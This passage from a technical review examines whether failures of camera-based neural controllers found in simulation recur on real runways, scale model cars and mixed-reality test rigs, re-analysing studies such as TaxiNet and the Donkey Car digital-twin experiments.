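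Now suppose the network always reports a heading c degrees higher than the true one. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight along it, the law still calls for a correction, so the aircraft turns away. It settles on a straight path parallel to the centre line once the two terms cancel. At that point the true heading error and the steering angle are both zero, which gives

0 = −0.74p − 0.44c, so p = −0.44c / 0.74 ≈ −0.59c.

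Each degree of bias therefore moves the aircraft about 59 centimetres to one side, and a bias of just over 2.5 degrees takes it past a 1.5-metre limit. The result doesn't depend much on the exact coefficients. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes an earlier version of the replica that used a different law for the rudder command. Under that law, each degree of bias would move the aircraft 53 centimetres, and it would pass the limit at 2.8 degrees.

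Errors in the two estimates can also add up. A constant 1-metre error in the estimated offset moves the aircraft 1 metre, and a 1-degree heading bias moves it another 0.59 metres if it acts in the same direction. Either error alone would be within the limit, but together they exceed it.

How long an error lasts matters as well. In a simplified model of the replica's motion, a heading bias of 4 degrees takes about eight seconds, or 40 metres of runway, to push the aircraft past 1.5 metres. If the same bias lasts only two seconds, the aircraft strays by about half a metre and then returns. (Delay in processing the images would leave the final offset unchanged but make the aircraft slower to settle.)

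In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann compared two networks for NASA's test system. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line, and the other made substantial errors at larger offsets on the opposite side. Despite these errors, both kept the aircraft on track satisfactorily in X-Plane, which He and Schumann attribute to the robustness of the steering program.

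On a real aircraft, a misaligned camera mount could cause a steady bias. If the camera points 2.5 degrees to one side of its direction in the training images, the network may treat the offset as a change in the aircraft's heading. A simulator with a perfectly aligned camera would never show this problem. He, Yu and colleagues list misalignment among the camera faults worth testing, but their published experiments cover only brightness, contrast and dirt.

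### What the replica's safety proof assumes

Julian and colleagues first tested the replica in 400 random simulations, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line. They then searched for the smallest image disturbances that would make it fail. Changing each pixel by at most 2.8% of the full brightness range, with the changes chosen at every step to do the most harm, was enough to steer the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centre line. The random simulations had not revealed this weakness, which is one reason to want a proof that covers all the images the camera might produce.

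Katz and colleagues proved that the replica keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large range of starting positions. They also proved that the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds if it starts on the runway and within 10 degrees of the right heading. For the proof, they trained a second neural network to generate the image the camera would see from any given position, then checked the controller against every image this network could produce. The proof assumes that the generator covers all the images that matter. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Two extra inputs represented all variation not explained by the aircraft's offset and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash was visible. The team left other weather and times of day for future work, and excluded the extreme values of the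 two extra inputs because these often produced images with visible defects. Even the training images did not match the generator's output exactly, so the team measured the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator could make. None of the evidence involves photographs of a real runway.

### What happened on real runways

One demonstration from around 2020 was not a physical test, though it is easy to mistake for one. It used run-time assurance, in which conventional software monitors the network and takes over if the aircraft seems to be in danger. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors that estimated the cross-track error from satellite positioning, from conventional image processing and from motion sensors. Another monitor judged whether the current image resembled the training data. The system could let the aircraft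 continue, slow it down or stop it, depending on where it was likely to end up.

To show that this worked, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's project page describes the demonstration as based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and refers to a "simulated defect" in the learned component. It is unclear from either description whether a real aircraft moved, though the preset times of day suggest a simulator. Either way, the demonstration was meant to show that monitors could contain a known weakness, not to check whether a simulated failure would recur on a runway.

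In 2025, Boeing ran tests with a real aircraft at a NASA site in California (Boeing, 2025). It used a specially equipped Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft that the Stanford replica simulates. Engineers in a trailer converted air traffic control instructions into digital messages and sent them to the aircraft. The pilots either followed the instructions themselves or switched on the automatic taxi system, which steered using the route and sensor data. According to NASA, the aircraft could follow the instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot. The surrounding airport activity was simulated.

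Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the tests were part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how to regulate safety-related AI. Boeing describes a machine-learning component that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a separate control system that uses the results to operate the steering, thrust and brakes. An EASA (2025) conference agenda lists Dragos Margineantu, a co-author of the earlier VerifAI study, among the presenters of Boeing's automatic taxiing project. But Boeing's public accounts give no cross-track errors or failure rates, and they don't mention replaying conditions that had caused failures in a simulator.

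Airbus's 2020 trials were part of its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project, which Airbus (2026) describes as exploring physical feasibility. The company then turned to harder conditions, such as bad weather, in a project called DragonFly, and by January 2023 it was testing DragonFly's taxi assistance on an A350-1000 airliner (Airbus, 2023). A later project, Optimate, used a truck fitted with an A350 cockpit, cameras, LiDAR and radar. FlightGlobal reports that the truck taxied automatically at Toulouse airport, and Comoglio (2026) reports that the project totalled 500 hours on the tarmac. A truck can expose cameras to real taxiways and weather, but it does not respond to steering like an airliner.

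Other companies have reached the same stage. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (2025) reports that a Cessna 208B modified by Joby Aviation taxied autonomously in Hawaii in July 2025. All these trials show that automatic taxiing can work on real airfields. They provide little evidence about whether failures found in simulation also occur there, because a successful drive in ordinary conditions doesn't show what would have happened at an intersection or with a strong shadow in view.

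A direct test would need few runs. If a real aircraft failed as often as the original TaxiNet did in X-Plane, over the same mix of conditions, the chance of ten randomly chosen runs all succeeding would be about 1 in 400. Ten successes would be strong evidence that the failure rate is lower on real runways than in the simulator. The shadow failure would be a good first test because the simulator predicts a distinctive pattern: good tracking at noon, poor tracking two or three hours later under a clear sky, and better tracking at that later hour under cloud. Taxiing in the opposite direction would offer another comparison, since a shadow that falls ahead of the aircraft in one direction falls behind it in the other.

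Choosing the network would be harder. A network trained only on X-Plane images might fail on a real runway, with or without a shadow, because real photographs look different. Engineers could retrain it on real photographs, but the aircraft would then be using a different network from the one that failed in the simulator.

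## Matched tests on scale cars and their digital twins

Scale cars allow much larger experiments than the 23 track runs at GoMentum, because someone can pick up a car that leaves the track and put it back. A scale car is a model car with a camera, a small computer, and motors that the computer controls. Like a full-size car, it drives in a real closed loop, with real camera images and real wheel grip.

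The best-known experiment of this kind is by Stocco and colleagues, posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They drove 321 test laps with a small physical car and another 321 with its digital twin, and estimated that the car and track cost about $500. They ran every test on both the car and the twin, including tests passed in simulation, so their results can be used to estimate what share of the real failures also occurred in simulation. The GoMentum results could not be used to estimate this reliably.

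### The main platforms

*Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (Li, Auerbach and Okhrin, 2024) compares about 30 research platforms. This section lists four of the best known, with the paper's prices.

| Platform | Size | Sensors | Simulator | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Car | 1:10 or 1:16 | Camera; LiDAR and motion sensors optional | Gym-Donkeycar | $350 |
| DeepRacer (Amazon) | 1:18 | Camera and motion sensor; second camera and LiDAR optional | Gazebo, Amazon's cloud simulator | $400 |
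| Duckietown | 34 cm long | Camera, motion sensor, distance sensor | Gym-Duckietown, Gazebo | $450 |
| F1TENTH (now RoboRacer) | 1:10 | LiDAR and motion sensor; camera optional | F1TENTH Gym, Gazebo | $3,800 |

F1TENTH cars race at high speed and rely mainly on LiDAR, so in their usual form they are of little use for studying camera-based steering. Duckietown robots use cameras, but they turn by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds, so they don't move like a car. DeepRacer steers like a car but depends heavily on Amazon's online services. Stocco and colleagues chose the Donkey Car because it was the only platform they found with a simulator, an active community and support for learning from human driving.

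### How Stocco and colleagues matched the two worlds

The physical car was a 1:16 Donkey Car on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The team imported a photograph of the track into the simulator so that its shape and colours matched. They gave the simulated camera the same height, 160-degree field of view and rate of 21 images a second as the real one. They calibrated the real steering so that a full command turned the wheels by 25 degrees, as in the simulator, and set the throttle for a top speed of 5 km/h. The battery also needed attention, because the car drove worse when the voltage dropped.

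The team tested three designs of steering network. DAVE-2, designed at Nvidia, and Epoch, a simpler network, steer from the current image alone. Chauffeur also uses information from the previous 100 images. For each design, the team trained one network on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and another on 30 laps with the physical car. Before the difficult tests, each of the six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track in the environment its training data came from.

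The simulator records the car's exact position, but the physical car stores only images and commands. To measure the physical car's cross-track error, the team estimated its position from its camera images. They drove the simulated car along five lines parallel to the centre of the track, collecting 5,362 images with known positions. They then used CycleGAN, a neural network that restyles images from one source to resemble those from another, to make these images look like photographs of the real track. Finally, they trained another network to estimate the car's position from the restyled images and applied it to real photographs.

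To check the estimator, the researchers placed the physical car by hand along the same five lines and took 6,638 photographs. The average error was 2.34 centimetres, or 4.5% of the track's width, which is small enough to tell a car near the centre from one near the edge. But the car stood still, so the check didn't include the blur and vibration of driving.

### Similar steering angles but different paths

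In ordinary driving, the simulated and physical cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles for all three designs, but their distributions of track position differed statistically. The physical cars took less smooth paths, with sharper and more frequent corrections.

These two findings are compatible because a distribution shows how often each steering angle occurred but not when. If two cars make the same steering movements, but one makes each of them a tenth of a second later, their steering distributions are identical. At 5 km/h, however, the late car travels another 14 centimetres before it starts to turn, so it takes a different path through the bend. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the different paths are partly caused by delay in the real car's mechanical parts and by noisier images.

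The difference in position was large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. Fifty laps produce about 8,000 images per network, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Some of the difference may come from measurement error, since positions were exact in the simulator but estimates on the real track were off by a couple of centimetres.

### What share of failures occurred in both worlds?

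To make the networks fail, the team altered the camera images during driving with 19 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur, artificial fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. Across three network designs, this gave 285 settings, and the team drove one real and one simulated lap for each. They scored each lap from 0, for no failure, to 15, for a car that left the track in the first section and couldn't return. Failures scored lower if they happened later in the lap or if the car returned to the track.

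The physical and simulated cars had the same score in 165 settings (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%). Stocco and colleagues conclude that testing results carry over in nearly 60% of conditions.

That standard is strict, since two cars that both leave the track but in different sections count as a disagreement. Comparing only passes and failures comes closer to testing whether a simulated failure is real. The paper doesn't print a pass/fail table for all 285 settings, but one can be reconstructed from its other counts.

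| | Failed on the physical car | Passed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed in simulation** | 181 | 18 |
| **Passed in simulation** | 25 | 61 |

(The paper gives 88 simulated passes in one place and 86 in another, so each number could be off by a few.)

On these figures, about 91% of the simulated failures were real, and the simulator found about 88% of the real failures. Both rates are much better than you would expect from the 58%, but they are high in large part because the tests were harsh. The physical car failed in 72% of all settings, so 72% of settings picked at random would have been real failures too. The simulator clearly did better than random picking, but a smaller share of its failures would probably be real in a test programme where failures are rare.

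The missed failures are more worrying. On the real track, the car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 settings it had passed in simulation. DAVE-2 had the most clean laps in simulation and accounted for 16 of the 25 missed failures.

The three designs ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real track, but simulation exaggerated the differences between them. DAVE-2 completed more than twice as many clean laps as Epoch in simulation (38 against 18), but only about a quarter more on the real track (29 against 23).

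Agreement also depended on the type of corruption.

| Corruption | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
| Artificial weather | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| **All** | **88 of 285** | **79 of 285** |

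The totals are close only because the differences partly cancel out. The physical car did slightly better with noise, weather and low resolution, but much worse with blur and changes in brightness. When brightness, contrast and saturation were changed, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur together fell from 13 clean laps to 2. This may be because real images already contain some blur and uneven light, so the same added corruption leaves them harder to interpret, but the experiment didn't test this.

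After leaving the track, the physical car also recovered less often than the simulated one. It returned to the track in 15 of 206 failures, compared with 45 of 197 in simulation. A simulator that overestimates recovery could make a serious failure look like a brief departure from the track.

### Attacks that worked better in simulation

The team also tried a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed pattern of small pixel changes designed to push a network's steering in one direction whatever the camera sees. They added the pattern to the images digitally, at normal or double strength, either for the whole lap or only near a bend. They tested 36 settings in each world.

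This time simulation overestimated the danger of the attacks, which caused failures in 32 settings in simulation and 22 on the physical car. No setting had a worse score on the physical car than in simulation. DAVE-2 failed every time in both. Chauffeur failed in 8 of its 12 settings in simulation but in none on the real track.

The results support a narrower claim than Stocco and colleagues' conclusion that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. Ten of the 32 failures in simulation were false alarms. It matters more whether a network that resists an attack in simulation also resists it in reality, but only four settings test this, because in the other 32 the network had already failed in simulation. All four involved Chauffeur, which also resisted the attacks in reality, but four successes out of four are compatible with a real failure rate as high as one in two.

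The simulated and physical cars presumably also faced different attack patterns. The method computes each pattern from the training images of the network under attack, and the two cars used different networks trained on different images.

### Using the network's uncertainty to choose physical tests

Since the simulator missed some failures, the team looked for a way to identify suspicious passes in simulation. They ran the network many times on each simulated image, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Large variation suggests that the network's output is uncertain. They proposed repeating a test on the physical car only if this uncertainty was above the median for that network.

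| Simulated passes | Failed on the physical car | Passed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty (repeat) | 21 | 21 |
| Low uncertainty (skip) | 4 | 40 |

Half of the high-uncertainty tests failed on the physical car, compared with 9% of the others. The 42 repeated tests contained 21 of the 25 missed failures, whereas 42 tests chosen at random would have contained about 12. Uncertainty was a useful warning sign in these tests, but the car's simulated position was not. Most of the benefit came from DAVE-2, for which the method caught 14 of 16 failures. Epoch had only one failure to catch.

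The reduction in testing is less impressive than the paper suggests. Using the median as the threshold skips about half of the tests, however well uncertainty predicts failure. The skipped tests included four failures, all severe ones in which the car left the track and didn't recover. The method therefore missed 19% of the 21 severe failures. The paper reports 5%, which matches dividing the four failures by all 86 tests, including the 61 that the physical car passed.

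The time saving that Stocco and colleagues report also appears to be wrong. They give about 12.8 hours, at an average of five minutes per physical test. But skipping 44 tests at five minutes each saves 3 hours and 40 minutes, and running all 86 would have taken only a little over 7 hours. The published hours match the result of treating the percentages of tests skipped as numbers of tests. For example, the method skipped 19 tests for DAVE-2, or 51%, and 51 tests of five minutes each would take the stated 4.3 hours.

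### What the Donkey Car study leaves open

The biggest limitation is that no single network drove in both the simulator and the real world. The team trained one network on simulator images and another on real images, then compared their failures. Their results show how well one development process in simulation predicts the outcome of a parallel process in reality, but a developer usually wants to know whether the particular network that failed in the simulator will also fail on the vehicle.

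Training separate networks for the simulator and the physical car could have raised or lowered the agreement between them. Each network received the kind of images it was trained on, which removed much of the perception gap and may have raised agreement. But two networks of the same design can behave differently just because their training data differ. The team could have measured that effect by training two networks on separate sets of simulator laps and counting how often they disagreed in the simulator, but the paper reports no such comparison.

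The disturbances were also artificial in both the simulated and physical tests. For the fog tests, software added the same kind of fog to simulated and real camera images. This made the conditions easy to match, but it left out one of the hardest problems in simulating bad weather, which is reproducing how it looks through a real camera. Good agreement under software-generated fog is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict failures in real fog.

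Finally, the team drove each setting only once in simulation and once on the real track. If the Donkey Car's results varied from run to run as much as those at GoMentum, some of the disagreements between simulator and track would also have appeared between two real laps with the same setting. Repeating even a few dozen settings would have shown how many. The team also ran every lap on one track, which the networks had already seen in training.

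### Can two simulators predict failures better than one?

Stocco and colleagues suggested using several simulators with different weaknesses. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Two is Better Than One* with BeamNG and Udacity, two general-purpose simulators that use different physics software. They called the pair "digital siblings".

In each test, the car had to drive along a road without leaving its lane. An automated search generated 10,260 tests, which the team grouped by how many bends the road had and how sharply it curved. For each group, they multiplied the share of runs that failed in the Udacity simulator by the share that failed in the BeamNG simulator. If every run in a group failed in Udacity but none failed in BeamNG, the product was zero and the method predicted no failure.

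Multiplying the simulators' failure rates is a good way to suppress false alarms. One group of roads with three bends caused failures only in Udacity, and the combined method correctly dismissed those failures. But the method also dismisses a real failure if it appears in only one simulator. Even when the simulators agree, the product can be misleading, since two failure rates of 50% give a combined score of 25%. Testers more worried about missed failures than false alarms might prefer to investigate any failure in either simulator.

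Biagiola and colleagues measured how well the scores identified groups of roads with at least one failure. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2 here. The table averages their results over the same three network designs.

| Training images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
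|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator images | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Simulator images restyled to look real | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The combination beat both simulators in four of six cases, but on average it was barely better than BeamNG. It mainly helps testers who don't know which simulator is better, since it protects them from relying on the worse one. All the predictions were less accurate for networks that drove on realistic-looking images, perhaps partly because these networks failed less often, which makes failures harder to predict.

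Biagiola and colleagues predicted failures in a third simulator, the Donkey Car's digital twin. No physical car drove the test roads, so the study is not evidence about physical failures. The researchers justified substituting the twin for the real car by citing the finding that the two had statistically indistinguishable steering angles. But the same experiment had found that the two cars took different paths and that many of their failures did not match. Even a method that predicted the twin's failures perfectly would be wrong about the real car wherever their failures differ.

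Lambertenghi and colleagues raise the same objection to digital siblings and to MultiSim, a newer method (2026) that searches for failures across several simulators. They argue that the reported benefits don't establish that simulators that agree with each other will also agree with a physical vehicle. Two simulators may agree because they share a mistake, such as omitting the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels.

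No independent repeat of the Donkey Car experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella published a replication study in 2023, but it concerned the difference between single-image and closed-loop testing. In the closest later work, a 2025 experiment on a similar car, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco replaced simulated parts with real ones in stages. That experiment shares an author with the original study, so a repeat by an unconnected laboratory would be more convincing.

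### What a scale car can show about a full-size one

Most research on scale cars doesn't try to establish whether results transfer to full-size vehicles. Li and colleagues write that the platforms exist for teaching and for research on small cars themselves, not for transferring techniques to full-size vehicles. *Reduced Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (2025), a review of experiments with such vehicles, still lists transfer to real vehicles as a topic for future work. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, nine used small vehicles or robots, and only one investigated whether they are suitable substitutes for full-size cars.

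Petrović (2023), a co-author of that study, had earlier tested a Donkey Car on tasks such as object detection, mapping and steering for his master's thesis, *Small-scale cars for autonomous driving research*. He compared the results with public data from full-size self-driving cars and concluded that small cars can support such research at an acceptable level. This helps in choosing equipment, but a small car can perform the same tasks as a full-size one and still fail under different conditions than that car does.

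Some differences between scale cars and full-size cars follow directly from size. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Enlarging the Donkey Car's track 16 times would make it 8.3 metres wide and 176 metres long, with bends of 16 times the radius. A full-size car would then have the same sideways acceleration at 20 km/h, four times the small car's speed. But it would take four times as long to get through each bend, so its camera would record four times as many images there. A delay of 50 milliseconds on the small car would matter as much as one of 200 milliseconds on the large car.

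At 80 km/h, the full-size car would take as long to get through the bend as the small car, so the timing would match. But its sideways acceleration would be 16 times greater, and its tyres might slip where the small car's would not. No speed matches both the timing and the forces. The position estimator's error also grows with the track, from 2.34 centimetres to about 37.

*Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing, notes that small cars differ from real racing cars in their sensors, computers and chassis stiffness, as well as their size. A larger model car may reduce some of these differences. *A Small-Scale Robot for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes F1SIXTH, a 1:6-scale car intended to move more like a full-size car than the 1:10-scale F1TENTH does.

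The gap between simulation and reality could be larger or smaller for a full-size car than for the Donkey Car, so the 29% of simulated passes that failed on the Donkey Car is not an estimate for any other vehicle. The Donkey Car drove slowly around a single indoor track with no traffic, and its simulator still missed some failures, so a simulator of a city street might miss more. But a cheap model car also has crude steering, a simple camera and a battery whose voltage affects how it drives. A manufacturer can measure its vehicle far more precisely and build a better simulator.

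To find out whether scale cars can predict the failures of full-size ones, researchers would have to run the same network under the same conditions in a simulator, on a scale car and on a full-size car. They could then check whether the simulator missed the same failures on both cars.

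## Replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time

The earlier Donkey Car study measured how often results from a simulator and a physical car differed, but it could not explain why, because the images, the vehicle and the network all changed at once. To find a cause, researchers have to keep the controller fixed and replace one simulated part with a real one.

In a 2025 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same two controllers for a small model car on matching courses in four set-ups: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and the real world. The vehicle is real from the second set-up onward, most of the sensor data from the third, and the obstacles only in the fourth.

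Suppose a controller fails in pure simulation but passes in the real world. If the failure disappears when a real vehicle replaces the simulated one, the simulator's vehicle model probably caused it. If the failure persists until the images are real too, the simulated images are the more likely cause.

The same reasoning works for failure rates. Let F(images, vehicle) be the failure rate, with S for simulated and R for real. The difference between reality and pure simulation splits into two parts:

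F(R,R) − F(S,S) = [F(S,R) − F(S,S)] + [F(R,R) − F(S,R)].

The first bracket is the effect of making the vehicle real while the images are still simulated, and the second is the effect of making the images real. The vehicle's effect could be different with real images. Checking that would require real images with a simulated vehicle, which is hard because a real camera would have to be wherever the simulated car went.

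### How a real car drives through simulated images

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing depends on knowing exactly where the real car is. Lambertenghi and colleagues put reflective markers on the car and the obstacles, and four infrared cameras around the track measured their positions 100 times a second. When the team checked the system against two markers 240 millimetres apart, the average error was 0.4 millimetres.

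The software gives a virtual car in the simulator the same position and heading as the real one. The simulator renders the view from the virtual car's camera, and the controller uses that image, instead of one from the real car's camera, to compute a command for the real car. The real car moves, the infrared cameras measure its new position, and the cycle repeats.

In mixed reality, the simulator renders only the virtual obstacles, and the software lays them over the real camera image. The colour of each pixel is

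C = αV + (1 − α)R,

where V is the virtual colour, R is the real colour and α is the opacity of the virtual object at that pixel. Where there is no virtual object, α is 0 and the real pixel stays unchanged. For the depth sensor, the software keeps the smaller of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, so a virtual box hides the floor behind it. The colour formula has no such check, so it would also draw a virtual box over a real object standing in front of it. That matters little on a nearly empty track.

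The team checked how accurately the software placed virtual obstacles by comparing the outlines of real and virtual boxes at matching positions. They divided the area the two outlines shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. A single box scored 0.90 at a distance of 120 and 0.68 at 160 centimetres. Two boxes side by side at 160 centimetres scored 0.29, equivalent to shifting a box sideways by more than half its width. The team attributes the poor match near the edges of the image to lens distortion and calibration errors.

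Outdoors, satellite positioning usually has to replace the infrared cameras, and small errors in heading then matter. If the heading is off by half a degree, a virtual pedestrian 20 metres ahead of the car appears about 17 centimetres too far to one side.

### Two controllers on three courses

The car was a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor (called LiDAR in the study) that had a range of up to 5 metres. The first controller was a DAVE-2 network that turned camera images into driving commands. The team trained it without simulated images, using 50 laps in which a person drove the real car and steered around obstacles.

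The other controller was a conventional LiDAR system with no learned perception. It grouped nearby depth points into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed that path. It used the infrared tracking system to locate itself, so the experiment did not test its localization.

The first two courses used the same track in a robotics lab, and the camera network had been trained on laps of that track. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches, where the car had time to react. The hard course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a larger room with a cluttered background, a differently coloured floor, thinner lane markings and no centre line.

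A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Controller and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
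| LiDAR system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR system, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the same camera network, the simulator gave false alarms on the hard course and missed every failure in the new room, so a developer could not correct its results by assuming it was consistently too strict or too lenient.

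On the hard course, the network left the lane while avoiding an obstacle in every run with simulated images, whether the car was real or simulated. The failure rate fell from 100% to zero when most of the image was real. If the images made no difference and the runs were independent, a split as extreme as five failures against none would occur less than 1% of the time.

In the new room, the real car left the track in all three runs, after completing 37% of the course on average. The team suggests that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid how unfamiliar the room looked. With only three runs in each set-up, chance alone would produce such a complete split between them one time in ten.

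The LiDAR system had the opposite problem on the hard course. It never failed in simulation but failed in half of the real runs, with two collisions and two lane departures. The mixed-reality runs produced the same number of each, and the collisions happened in the same place as in the real runs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the car failed twice, hitting a different obstacle and leaving the lane in a different part of the track, so comparing only the number of failures would wrongly suggest partial agreement with the real runs.

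The failure rates in mixed reality and the real world match exactly partly by luck, since four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16 to 84%. The rate measured in the real world may also be slightly too low because of how the team decided when to stop testing. They did at least five real runs of each lab course and continued until four had succeeded, so the LiDAR system's eighth and last run had to be a success.

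Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the cars' paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two paths when their points are paired in order to make that gap as small as possible. For the camera network on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in pure simulation, 3.55 metres in vehicle-in-the-loop and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. The two large distances mostly reflect the failures already counted, since a run that ends less than halfway round can't match a complete lap. On the easy course, where every run finished, the distances were 0.53, 0.43 and 0.27 metres. The study doesn't report the distance between one real run and another, so some of the remaining 0.27 metres may be ordinary variation.

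### Removing the sensing errors

Because the LiDAR system detects obstacles separately from planning, the team could also bypass detection and give the planner the obstacles' true positions. They then repeated the hard course eight times in simulation and eight times with the real car.

| Obstacle positions | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the system | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
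| True positions supplied | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With the true obstacle positions, the distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner and the real steering could therefore handle the course when the obstacle information was correct. The study attributes the real failures to the system detecting obstacles late.

The vehicle may still matter. The real car turned less sharply than the simulated one, and a late detection is more dangerous for a car that needs more room to turn. That could explain why two vehicle-in-the-loop runs failed although the same simulated depth data caused no failures in pure simulation. The failure rate rose by 25 percentage points when the real vehicle replaced the simulated one, and by another 25 when mostly real sensor data replaced the simulated data. With eight runs per setup, neither increase is distinguishable from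 chance.

### Throttle, steering and braking

The team replayed the same recorded commands on the real and simulated cars to measure the actuation gap directly. The real values below are averages from the study, and the simulated values were calculated from the differences it reports.

| Measurement | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the throttle test | 2.87 m | 3.74 m |
| Average speed in the throttle test | 0.61 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
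| Turning radius to the left | 1.79 m | 0.98 m |
| Turning radius to the right | 1.14 m | 0.98 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.16 m |

The first two rows contradict each other. Each throttle test lasted three seconds, so the simulated car cannot have gone 30% farther than the real one at an average speed 70% lower. The real car's numbers are also inconsistent, since three seconds at 0.61 metres per second is 1.83 metres, not 2.87. Averaging over the three throttle settings can't explain this, because every test was the same length. Perhaps the speeds include time when the car was standing still. Until the team explains the discrepancy, neither the 30% nor the 70% is a reliable measure of the simulator's error.

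The steering results are more informative. The simulated car turned equally sharply in both directions, but the real car's turning circle was more than 50% wider to the left than to the right. At their average turning radii, one metre of a left turn would change the real car's heading by 32 degrees and the simulated car's by 58. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator's settings came from right turns. Tests on only right-hand bends would have missed most of this error.

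When the cars had to follow target points, their paths differed by 38 centimetres on sharp turns but by 7 to 13 centimetres on gentler courses. In this test, the steering program could correct the car's position as it drove, which may be why the differences stayed fairly small.

The simulated braking distance was only 2 centimetres too short. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, where the real car did the braking, the distance was 5 centimetres longer than in the real-world test. Such a difference can't come from a vehicle model, so it presumably reflects variation between runs or in when the brakes came on. (The published decelerations are not usable. Stopping from 0.43 metres per second within 18 centimetres takes about 0.5 metres per second squared, and the study gives values far below that.)

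The team reports that paths were over 90% more accurate in vehicle-in-the-loop testing than in simulation. A large improvement is almost guaranteed, because the vehicle-in-the-loop and real-world tests use the same car. Some of the reported paths differ by only a millimetre or two, which is very little for two separate drives of a cheap model car, so the simulator may have recorded the same drive a second time.

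### Did perception matter more than the vehicle?

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the perception gap contributed more to the differences in behaviour than the actuation gap did. The results on the hard course support this for their camera network, but it is much less clear that the conclusion holds for other controllers and simulators.

One reason is that the network had learned only from real images. The simulator's images looked very different, scoring 0.21 on structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure on which identical images score 1. According to the paper, the simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the gap. A network trained on both kinds of image might have passed the hard course in simulation, and the actuation gap might then have been the larger of the two. Repeating the experiment with such a network would show how much of the false alarm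 came from the training data.

The test was also unlikely to reveal any effect of replacing the simulated vehicle with a real one. The network already failed every software-in-the-loop run of the hard course, so the replacement could not have added any failures there. In the throttle test, the real car averaged about 0.6 metres per second. At that speed and 20 images a second, it moves 3 centimetres between images, which gives the network far more opportunities to correct a steering error than it would have in a full-size car at road speed. The experiment also can't show how much timing contributes to the gap, because the team ran both controllers on the same workstation in all four set-ups to keep the delays similar.

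Mixed reality had an advantage too, because most of its image came straight from the real camera. In the obstacle tests, its images scored 0.93 for structural similarity, but that score covers the whole image, including the pixels the software never changed, so it is a weak measure of how realistic the virtual obstacles looked.

The same problem affects the result in the new room. The network failed there by leaving the track in an unfamiliar place, and the mixed-reality runs also took place in the real room, so their three failures were almost a repeat of the real test. The hard course is better evidence for mixed reality, because the network had to steer around obstacles that existed only in the image and did so in all five runs.

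The experiment shows that simulated images can cause a false alarm that persists when the vehicle is real. All the runs took place on three courses, which is too few to establish how often this happens, because repeating a course does not show what would happen on a different one.

### Full-size cars among virtual road users

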